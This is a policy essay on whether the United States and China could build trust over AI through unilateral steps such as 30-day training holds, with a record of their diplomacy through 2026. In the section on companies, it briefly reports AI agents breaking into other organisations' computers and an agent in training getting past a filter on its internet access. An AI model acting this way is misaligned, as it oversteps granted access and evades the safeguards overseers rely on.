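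Research can continue while large training runs are stopped. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the computation needed would fall by 9 to 29 per cent during a 30-day hold on training if researchers carried on as usual. The hold would therefore delay progress by less than a month, which makes it safer to offer but less convincing.

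Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Governments could accept inspectors at nuclear power plants because those inspections reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspecting an advanced AI model, however, might require a country to disclose algorithms, training data and plans for the model's use, which matter to the economy as well as the armed forces.

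They also think governments can make a technology easier to inspect. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the armed forces had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while the civilian space agencies kept their rockets above ground. Outsiders could then tell the two apart, although planners had chosen these arrangements for wartime survival and payload, not arms control. Similarly, a company could train its largest models at sites that do nothing else. Shutting down such a site would be visible.

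If there are no dedicated sites, Barnett's last resort is to disconnect the chips and let inspectors from the rival country confirm that they have no power. This would be convincing evidence that no training is happening in that building, but it would end the income from serving customers there and would not rule out training elsewhere. A training run that needs 10,000 to 100,000 processors is hard to hide in one place, but methods for spreading a run across many smaller clusters are improving.

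### Signals and guarantees

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) start from the danger that a rival will attack before the United States gains a decisive advantage, a danger Katzke and Futerman also describe. They ask how the United States could convince the rival that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival, which they call trampling. They use "restraint" to mean declining to use a dominant position, so a country can show restraint while developing AI at full speed.

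A costly signal is credible because of what a government gives up to send it, or would lose if it broke its word. A foreclosure guarantee instead removes the government's ability to override a rival's interests, even if it later wanted to.

Costly signals differ in when a government bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost. It bears a sunk cost immediately and an instalment cost later, whatever it does in the meantime. If it ties its hands, for example by making a public promise, it bears a cost only if it breaks its word. It bears a reducible cost immediately but can recover some of it by behaving well.

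Sunk costs are poor signals of restraint in their model, and a fixed-term pause in training closely resembles a sunk cost. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 100, a restrained one values it at zero, and either would lose 10 in a preventive war. The rival will attack unless it sees the signal. A restrained government will accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one will accept up to 110, because signaling lets it avoid the war and keep the chance to dominate later. The aggressive government will therefore accept any loss that the restrained one would.

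Kydd was more hopeful about costly steps because, in his model, a hostile state that takes one gives up a chance to exploit its rival. In Patell and Guest's model, the prize is still available to a government after it takes such a step.

A training hold falls somewhere between the two. It is a sunk cost in that nothing binds the government after the 30 days. But it also shortens the government's lead and makes it less likely ever to dominate anyone, which an aggressive government minds more than a restrained one does. Patell and Guest's model leaves this effect out because it assumes that the leader will eventually get its decisive advantage. If a 30-day hold would barely change the leader's chance of getting that advantage, their pessimism about sunk costs applies to the hold almost unchanged.

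Tying hands works in the model only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the prize, which is 100 in the example. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could impose so large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world would care less about foreign opinion. Intentions can also change when a new government takes office.

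They consider escrow more promising. The United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its commitment. Computer chips might suit this, since American companies could keep using chips remotely in another country, while the host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival. But nobody knows how large the deposit should be, and a country made enormously rich by AI might not mind the loss and might be strong enough to take the chips back.

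A foreclosure guarantee would require AI systems that either lacked the dangerous abilities or reliably refused to use them, whoever gave the order. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to be sure that no other system existed in secret, and that an apparently harmless system would not help design new weapons or build a successor that lacked the guarantee.

For the near term, Patell and Guest recommend several weaker measures together:

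- regular diplomacy, including unofficial talks
- a commitment to respect other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how a model should behave
- appointing officials with a record of restraint, and publishing rules for the government's own use of AI
- fuller reports to Congress on secret weapons programmes and covert action
- consulting Congress before any first strike

They also describe more speculative devices, such as a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks and a mechanism that would lock or destroy important American assets if the United States struck first. The closest precedent they give is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

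Some of the measures could backfire. New rules for AI weapons in secret programmes might lead a rival to think that such weapons were nearly ready. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, adds that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that fits their existing suspicions. He thinks that racing hard makes reassurance more difficult, but that restraint will not necessarily change impressions much.

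Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use one to threaten other countries. A modest signal may then be enough to keep the rival from attacking, and the signal needs to last only until the rival catches up. Osgood's small steps have their best chance in the same circumstances. However, Patell and Guest's package doesn't invite the rival to reciprocate, and they leave mutual commitments to later research.

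### What governments could tell each other

Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to stop AI development in case they decide they must. He does not recommend that one country slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind, and he thinks almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. He therefore proposes modest diplomatic steps. The United States and China could tell each other where their major AI data centres are and exchange updates on what their unreleased models can do.

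His two reasons are that the exchange would lay the groundwork for later inspections and would help each government judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. Because a government can share only what it knows, he would first require companies to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of hardware. He would also protect employees who report problems, and he mentions resident inspectors like those at US nuclear plants.

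A list of data centres has some value, because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large sites. A rival could check that every listed site exists but not that the list is complete, and governments may refuse to include military sites. The list would also show an enemy which sites to attack. Mueller notes that a country cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

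### Six candidate steps

The scores below run from 0 (the step fails the requirement) to 2 (it clearly meets the requirement). They are judgements, and a Chinese official might well score some rows differently.

| Step | Can the rival see it? | Can the initiator survive being ignored? | Does the rival value it? | Is it costly enough to be believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share data-centre locations | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
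| Share results of safety and capability tests | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Admit the rival's observers to evaluations | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pledge not to aim AI cyberattacks at certain targets, such as hospitals | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hold the largest training run for 30 days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Issue no new chip controls for a fixed time | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the scores in each row would be misleading, because a step that nobody can see has no effect on trust, however well it scores elsewhere. The training hold is the clearest example, since it has the only 2 for cost and would probably impress a rival more than any other step in the table if the rival could confirm it. Disconnecting the chips in front of inspectors would raise the hold's first score and lower its second.

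The two kinds of information sharing require little sacrifice and carry little risk. Even a hostile government would be willing to share information this way, since it could leave out a site or a worrying result. A rival can repeat the tests on a released model but has to trust the reported results for an unreleased one. Barnett adds that tests often miss important capabilities, so even an honest report may mislead. These steps are better suited to starting talks than to changing either side's view of the other's motives.

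A cyber pledge would cover attacks that neither country wants to suffer. But governments carry out cyberattacks in secret and deny them afterwards, so a rival might not learn for years that the pledge had been broken. Patell and Guest's proposal for fuller reports to Congress on covert action would help a little, since more people in Washington would know if a president broke the pledge.

Inviting observers to tests and promising no new chip controls are the only steps without a zero score. Observers would see a test happen and could ask questions, while the host could choose which model to show them and end the visits if the other side did not reciprocate. The risk is that observers learn how the model works. A promise to issue no new chip controls is easier to check, because governments publish export rules. Beijing cares about these controls, but existing ones would stay in force, which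 limits what the United States would give up. The United States could not recall chips that Chinese companies had bought while the promise was in effect. Beijing might also think Washington already owed it this promise under the Busan understanding, and so feel no need to respond.

China has no comparable lead in chips, so it would have to reciprocate in a different way, such as by allowing visits from observers. Osgood's rules permit this, but Washington would have to decide how many visits are equivalent to one quarter without new export controls.

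### Thirty-day holds from a six-month lead

Suppose side A is 180 days ahead of side B. A begins with the two steps that sacrifice little, sharing its data-centre locations and its test results. Then it announces, a month in advance, that it will suspend its largest training run for 30 days and start no other run of that size. It invites B to respond.

In the worst case, which we assume here, each hold that B does not match shortens A's lead by the full 30 days. A decides beforehand to accept a loss of at most 60 days from unmatched holds. It starts a new hold only if the length of that hold plus its losses so far is no more than 60 days. The table gives A's lead in days for four kinds of rival.

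| | B ignores every hold | B matches from the second hold on | B matches every hold | B only pretends to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| After the first hold | 150 | 150 | 180 | 150 |
| After the second hold | 120 | 150 | 180 | 120 |
| After the third hold | No third hold | 150 | 180 | 90 |
| Unmatched loss that A has counted | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If B ignores both holds, A stops after the second. It still has two-thirds of its lead, and it continues only the steps that give up little, so B can respond later. This is more patient than tit-for-tat, which would stop after one unanswered hold, and less patient than Osgood, who would continue for a considerable period. A gives a month's notice before each hold and waits a month at the end, so B has five months from the first announcement to respond. Most rivals who answered past unilateral steps did so within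 days. George H. W. Bush took almost six months to answer Gorbachev's troop cuts and would have narrowly missed this deadline.

If B matches every hold, Osgood would have A take larger steps. Under the limit, A can offer a hold of up to 60 days if it has no earlier unmatched loss. To go further, A's leaders would first have to raise the limit, since the officials running the programme can't do so themselves.

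In the dangerous case, shown in the last column, B announces holds but keeps training, so A's count of unmatched loss stays at zero while its lead shrinks by a month each time. After six holds the lead is gone, and A's stopping rule has not been triggered. A would probably notice sooner from B's new models, but 60 days of progress is worth only about 2.3 points on Epoch's index, which is within the uncertainty for a single model. The stopping rule protects A against a rival that openly ignores its holds, but to guard against cheating A needs inspectors or some other way of checking, and it should not count a hold as matched without one.

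Even an honest B has a reason to hesitate. If it matches A's hold exactly, it gives back the 30 days it has just gained and is again six months behind. B would gain more by responding with a step that doesn't slow it down, such as admitting observers. Osgood would readily accept that as reciprocation, but it would not restore A's lead, so A would have to decide how many days to take off its count in return.

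A's steps may also be slightly too small to persuade a deeply suspicious rival. A gives up a sixth of the lead with each hold, but by the earlier trust calculation, a government whose trust is one in ten would need to see a step worth at least a fifth of what is at stake.

### How large is the American lead?

An assumed lead of six months is close to most published estimates. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind leading American models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lead of six and a half months.

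The gap is narrower in some fields. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese models with American ones on cyber tasks. The Chinese models performed about as well as leading models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute found a somewhat longer lag on attacks that take many steps.

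In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, forecast that the overall gap between American and Chinese models might widen to nine months. American companies were making it harder to train on their models' outputs, a practice known as distillation, and Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. The same article cites an Epoch estimate of a six- to seven-month gap between two current models, the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

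The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, citing a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trail by 3 per cent. That figure compares scores on a single ranking, 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for the best American model, and does not convert the difference into time. On another ranking, which Tom's Hardware cites, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and the leading American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent. These percentages depend so heavily on the choice of tests that they are little use for deciding how many days a government can spare.

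Estimates in months can mislead too. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking one, how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures are backward-looking. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most leading Chinese models, suggest that the two gaps can differ a good deal. Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by a backward-looking average of four months, and by 8 index points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

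The forward-looking gap is the one that matters to A, because A needs to know how long it would stay ahead after a hold. This gap is also harder to estimate, because it depends on how many chips the follower will have and how much the follower's own models will speed up its research.

| Lead at the start | Lead left after two unanswered holds | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | One half |
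| 6 months | 4 months | One third |
| 7 months | 5 months | Two sevenths |
| 9 months | 7 months | Two ninths |

If the gap is six months, two unanswered holds would reduce it to four, the smallest Epoch has recorded since 2023. That would alarm Washington, although the gap has been that small before and the United States kept its lead. If the true gap were already four months, the United States would lose half of it under the same rule, and a prudent government would choose a lower limit or shorter holds.

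### Time that nobody can give back

The obvious objection to the holds is that a government can reopen a closed air base if its rival takes advantage, but it cannot recover a month in which the rival went on working. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the lead was only six to nine months and that "every month counts".

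The objection is stronger if AI speeds up the work of building better AI, since a small early lead could then grow into a much larger one, as Patell and Guest mention. A month's delay just before that speedup might matter as much as a year's delay at another time, and no government could be sure beforehand whether it was giving up such a month.

One reply is that China's pace partly depends on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buy specialized training data more cheaply a few months later. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about sixteen times as much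 computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but distillation is thought to cut that lead by about half.

If Chinese developers moved at half speed whenever American companies released nothing new, each 30-day hold would shorten A's lead by only 15 days, and A could carry out four unanswered holds within the same limit. But a hold on training would not slow Chinese developers immediately, because American companies would keep releasing models they had already trained and Chinese companies would keep learning from them. ChinaTalk therefore finds that limiting the laboratories' computing power would reduce the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might leave the gap unchanged or even widen it.

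By the same figures, computing power appears to bring diminishing returns. If a sixteenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving the American laboratories' computing power would then set them back about three months, a substantial delay but far less than half of what they have achieved.

The evidence for this is thin. ChinaTalk says estimates of what distillation contributes vary widely, and the sixteenfold figure changes as new data centres and export rules appear. American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data distillers collect, though it expects them to find ways around its defences. If the defences hold, a pause by American companies would do less to slow Chinese ones, but the lead should also grow towards 13 months, so 60 days would be a smaller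 part of it.

Racing also has effects that cannot be undone. Barnett classes the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because anyone with access can copy the model file, and its owner cannot prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A month's delay is permanent too, but governments have survived many delays.

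This reply is persuasive while AI development still needs people to direct most of it, and much less so once it doesn't. By then a month's delay might be decisive, and neither government would willingly accept one. Anyone who wants to try timed holds therefore has reason to start early, when a government gives up less by pausing. But an early hold is also weaker evidence of good faith.

A 60-day limit assumes that somebody in Washington can say how large a lead the United States needs. Qian asked people there how large a lead would make it safe to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies they favoured that they would always want a larger one. A government that thinks this way will consider two months too much to risk when its lead is six months, and probably also when its lead is twelve.

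## What the United States and China have done on AI, November 2024 to December 2026

By early December 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had tried a time-limited pause in training or anything like it. They had issued statements, started a dialogue and agreed to set up an alert channel, while Washington had tightened its controls on chips. Osgood's rules suggest asking whether one government made each of these moves alone, announced it and carried it out, and whether the other responded.

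### From Lima to Beijing

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, describes the statement as brief and non-binding, but claims that the two governments had not agreed to the same extent on any other shared problem in fifteen years. This claim overlooks at least their joint climate announcement of 2014. The Lima statement was joint, so neither side went first. Both governments gave up almost nothing by making it, and neither could inspect the other's command systems to check compliance.

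Official talks on AI did not resume for nearly two years. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for that autumn as the first under Trump.

Anthropic's model Mythos seems to have revived Beijing's interest. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says Chinese officials at first suspected that the model's abilities were American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. She says they later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from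 nonstate actors, according to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit*.

Bush and Gorbachev, who shared a similar fear about nuclear weapons in 1991, exchanged pledges within eight days. US and Chinese officials took four months to meet. Chinese and American assessments of the May summit differed. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, found the strategic competition unchanged.

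Washington had also made one concession by itself, approving sales to Chinese companies of the H200, an Nvidia AI chip one tier below the best. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, but Beijing held up the purchases. Lee describes an argument in Beijing between officials who want faster AI development and others who fear dependence on American technology. In November Bessent still reported few Chinese orders.

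The American offer to sell China second-best chips is the nearest either government came to a unilateral conciliatory step, and it shows how such a step can fail. The motive was at least partly commercial, and nobody in Washington presented the sales as an invitation to reciprocate. A suspicious official in Beijing could see the offer as a way to keep China dependent, which a hostile United States would also want. Yet according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026), loosening chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. Beijing may have wanted the controls lifted without wanting to rely on this particular chip.

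### The incident channel

In early June 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip controls. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson protested and asked Washington to change course. In July, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

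When news broke that Washington and Beijing would hold AI talks, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted them out of fear, because China was gaining the upper hand, and would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026). Osgood warned that a rival might take an opening gesture for a loss of nerve, and these commentators read even an offer to talk that way.

Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added, "Our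 guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

The next day the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

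The second exchange was due by November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He said the governments had agreed to establish the alert channel, so it was probably not yet working. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held the exchange as a separate meeting or compared any testing methods.

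The two governments gave up very little by agreeing to set up a channel, since either can stay silent. But a government that used it to report that its own AI system had escaped control would be admitting a weakness to its main rival. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another American company, Hugging Face, and the White House would surely hesitate to tell Beijing about a similar incident in a government laboratory. The first serious alert will therefore be better evidence of good faith than the agreement was.

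### The chip rule of 16 November

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet again, the Commerce Department moved to stop this. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to an overseas data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other places. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need new licences, because Washington thinks chips are especially likely to leak from there to China. Some recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

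Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days after the rule takes effect to get approval. If it took effect on the day of the announcement, they have until 14 February 2027. Washington could still soften the rule as part of a bargain in the few weeks before then.

The rule was unilateral and public, like a step in GRIT, but it raised tension instead of reducing it. The next day China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The June protest had contained no such threat. As in Osgood's cold war, the hostile move drew a faster response than the friendly one, the May protocol, which took four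 months to produce a meeting.

Beijing had not retaliated by 18 November, when Xi welcomed Trump at Shenzhen airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader. It then faced a more serious decision, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Extending the suspension after the chip rule would have been a concession that American manufacturers could easily notice, and letting it lapse would have been retaliation. Alicia Garcia Herrero, the economist who warned of a spiral of export controls, advised Beijing in The Straits Times not to bring back its controls on rare earths, saying that would wreck the trade truce.

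### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent described a more specific understanding. The Chinese account differs from both.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
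|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and AI should not launch major operations alone | No mention of military AI |
| Safety | "Joint guardrails", with no details | More communication and coordination to guard against safety risks, with AI always under human control |
| Chips | The H200 remains the best chip China can buy, and the new rule curbs remote access | Opposition to the new rule; disagreements should not escalate into conflict |

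VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither president had announced the military understanding beforehand and that no written statement after the talks included it. Xi's line about human control, as reported in Global Times, was nearly the same as one he had used in Washington in September, before anyone spoke of a military agreement. Bessent may therefore have presented a general remark as a specific promise. Or Xi may have agreed in private and Beijing preferred not to publish it. China's willingness to join a public commitment on nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024 makes this a little less likely.

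If both presidents did agree, the Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima statement, because it covers any major military operation and not only nuclear weapons, but it is also much less firm. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much a human must do. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute on a computer's recommendation has in some sense taken part in the decision.

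Those definitions would determine how much each side gives up by making the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has been trying to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. A rule that required real deliberation would slow both countries' forces, so accepting it would be a sacrifice. The version Bessent described requires little that either army would object to. Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

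The next chance to put any of this in writing is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet there for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek version of an Associated Press report from early December. The rest of the summit will probably add little on AI. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, and Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had already stripped down the agenda.

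### What the companies did

American AI companies came closer to practicing GRIT than either government did. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

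Anthropic's step was unilateral and public, and it came with a proposal for larger steps to follow. Its main rival promptly made a similar pledge. This is one of the few steps on AI that outsiders could check in some detail, because evaluators would work on site. The companies do take a risk, because evaluators may slow a release or take trade secrets. So far the companies have only announced the step. They will have carried it out when evaluators are at work in both, with enough access to find embarrassing problems and permission to publish them.

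Both companies had also interrupted some of their training that summer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to block its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models along with much of their other work, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for release in October.

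These pauses were a sacrifice, but the companies made them because their own systems had misbehaved, not to conciliate a rival. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI said it would resume when it had better safeguards, whatever its competitors did in the meantime. Even a reckless company might have paused in the same position, to avoid lawsuits or another break-in, so the pauses are weak evidence that either company would stop to reassure a rival.

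Still, they show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg notes that this weakens the industry's usual claim that it cannot leave the race.

There is no good public evidence that any Chinese developer responded to these steps by pausing its own training or promising to admit outside evaluators. The leading Chinese laboratories signed a voluntary safety pledge, which the China Focus essay compares to American companies' policies, but they had done so by 2025, before these steps, so the pledge cannot be a response.

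Several things could explain the silence. Amodei addressed his offer mainly to American competitors and governments, so a Chinese company had little reason to think it was invited. His essay, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), also described a Chinese lead as "creating significant national security risk", which would seem odd to a Chinese reader in a conciliatory proposal. A company that is behind also gains by using a leader's pause to catch up.

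Chinese developers also could not confirm the pauses, because a two-week stop is too short to show in finished models. They had only OpenAI's statements to rely on. Two American companies can match each other more easily, because they answer to the same courts, hire from the same pool of people and could admit the same evaluators. Even so, the response among American companies was incomplete. In an interview that month, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

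### The record against Osgood's four questions

| Move | Did one side act alone? | Did it announce the step? | Did it carry it out? | Was there an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | No | Yes | Apparently, but it required no change | None needed |
| American approval of H200 sales | Yes | Yes, but not as a conciliatory step | Yes | Few Chinese orders |
| Protocol against misuse of AI, May 2026 | No | Yes | Only as far as talks | Talks in September |
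| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | Yes | The dialogue began; the channel was still to come in November | None needed |
| American chip rule, 16 November 2026 | Yes, but hostile | Yes | Yes | A threat of countermeasures |
| Human control of military AI, 19 November 2026 | No | Only by the American side | Nobody can tell | None needed |
| Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear by December | OpenAI promised the same |
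| Pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Partly, sometimes afterwards | Yes, by their own account | None known from China |

The two governments made nearly all their friendly moves jointly, and their main unilateral move was hostile. Osgood complained of this pattern in the 1960s.

### Who could carry out a series of steps

A lasting US policy of GRIT would have to be Trump's own, and his statements on AI have varied. In September he wanted to leave AI alone. By 20 November he wanted joint guardrails because superintelligence "may be too super". The change followed technical outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited data centre construction. Beijing knows he might well change his mind again.

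Trump's cabinet is also divided over China, though not neatly into friends and opponents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips there. Bessent is more hawkish about chips but runs the AI talks. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department issued the November rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Politico reported that Bessent himself pushed it through. The rule cut off Chinese companies' access to rented chips shortly before he was due to discuss AI risks with Beijing.

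Bessent seems to have combined the two policies on purpose, so this was probably not a failure of coordination like the U-2 flight of May 1960. He told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He may be right that a government can restrict chips and still share warnings about accidents, as Kennedy attacked communism in Berlin two weeks after calling for peace. But unlike chip restrictions, Kennedy's speech took nothing from the other side. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, told Global Times that the rule came from domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. If people in Beijing share that view, they will also discount conciliatory American steps as the work of whichever department has the most power at the time.

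Congress will narrow Trump's choices further. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, and the new members take office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter controls on AI chips. Others in the party also want to slow American AI. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for Congress to urgently pause advanced development. Beijing would welcome a slowdown in American AI but resent stricter chip controls, and both might happen at once.

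Trump could delay the chip rule or promise no further controls until a fixed date without Congress, since the rule came from his administration. To put a hold on AI companies' training, he would need their cooperation or probably a new law, and he opposes regulation. He also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which rules out Patell and Guest's idea of leaving American chips in a third country as a deposit.

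A company that restrains itself also risks conflict with its own government. The China Focus essay mentions that the Pentagon banned Claude after Anthropic insisted on limits to the model's military use.

Xi has more control over his officials than Trump has over his, and the Chinese laboratories are close to the state, so Xi could probably keep to a declared policy more easily. It is less clear that he wants such a policy. Lee thinks Beijing sees AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, as a chance to leap ahead, and that it will pursue safety rules and faster deployment together. The dispute over the H200 shows that Chinese officials disagree as well, though less publicly. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, but he has not offered to slow its development, and his calls do not commit China to anything an outsider could check.

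The trade truce runs to 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit. The earlier example of two 30-day holds gave the rival five months to answer. If Trump announced such a series in Miami, it would end in mid-May, months after the truce had expired or the two governments had extended it. A series could begin with steps short enough to fit inside the truce, such as delaying enforcement of the chip rule in return for continued exports of critical minerals. That would be an ordinary trade bargain, but each side would be giving up something the other wanted.

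### Are the small agreements building trust?

Optimists can point to steps that have grown from a sentence about nuclear weapons to a regular dialogue, an agreed channel for alerts and talk of comparing safety tests. Axelrod argues that cooperation depends on both sides expecting more rounds, and Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again. Their relations also held up for at least a week after the chip rule. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that both sides might begin with something fairly easy because early results build trust, though he was recommending farm trade as easier than AI. Amodei made a similar case at the UN for AI itself, proposing to start with a ban that every country could accept, on using AI to make biological weapons, and to add verification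 later.

There is also a practical argument for a warning channel that does not depend on trust. The China Focus essay points out that such a channel needs only one official with authority on each side, and that both governments would suffer if they misread an accident. Junmin Wang, a sociologist writing for DigiChina, thinks the new trade boards may not build trust but could still prevent surprise moves that threaten the truce. The 1963 hotline was valuable for the same reason.

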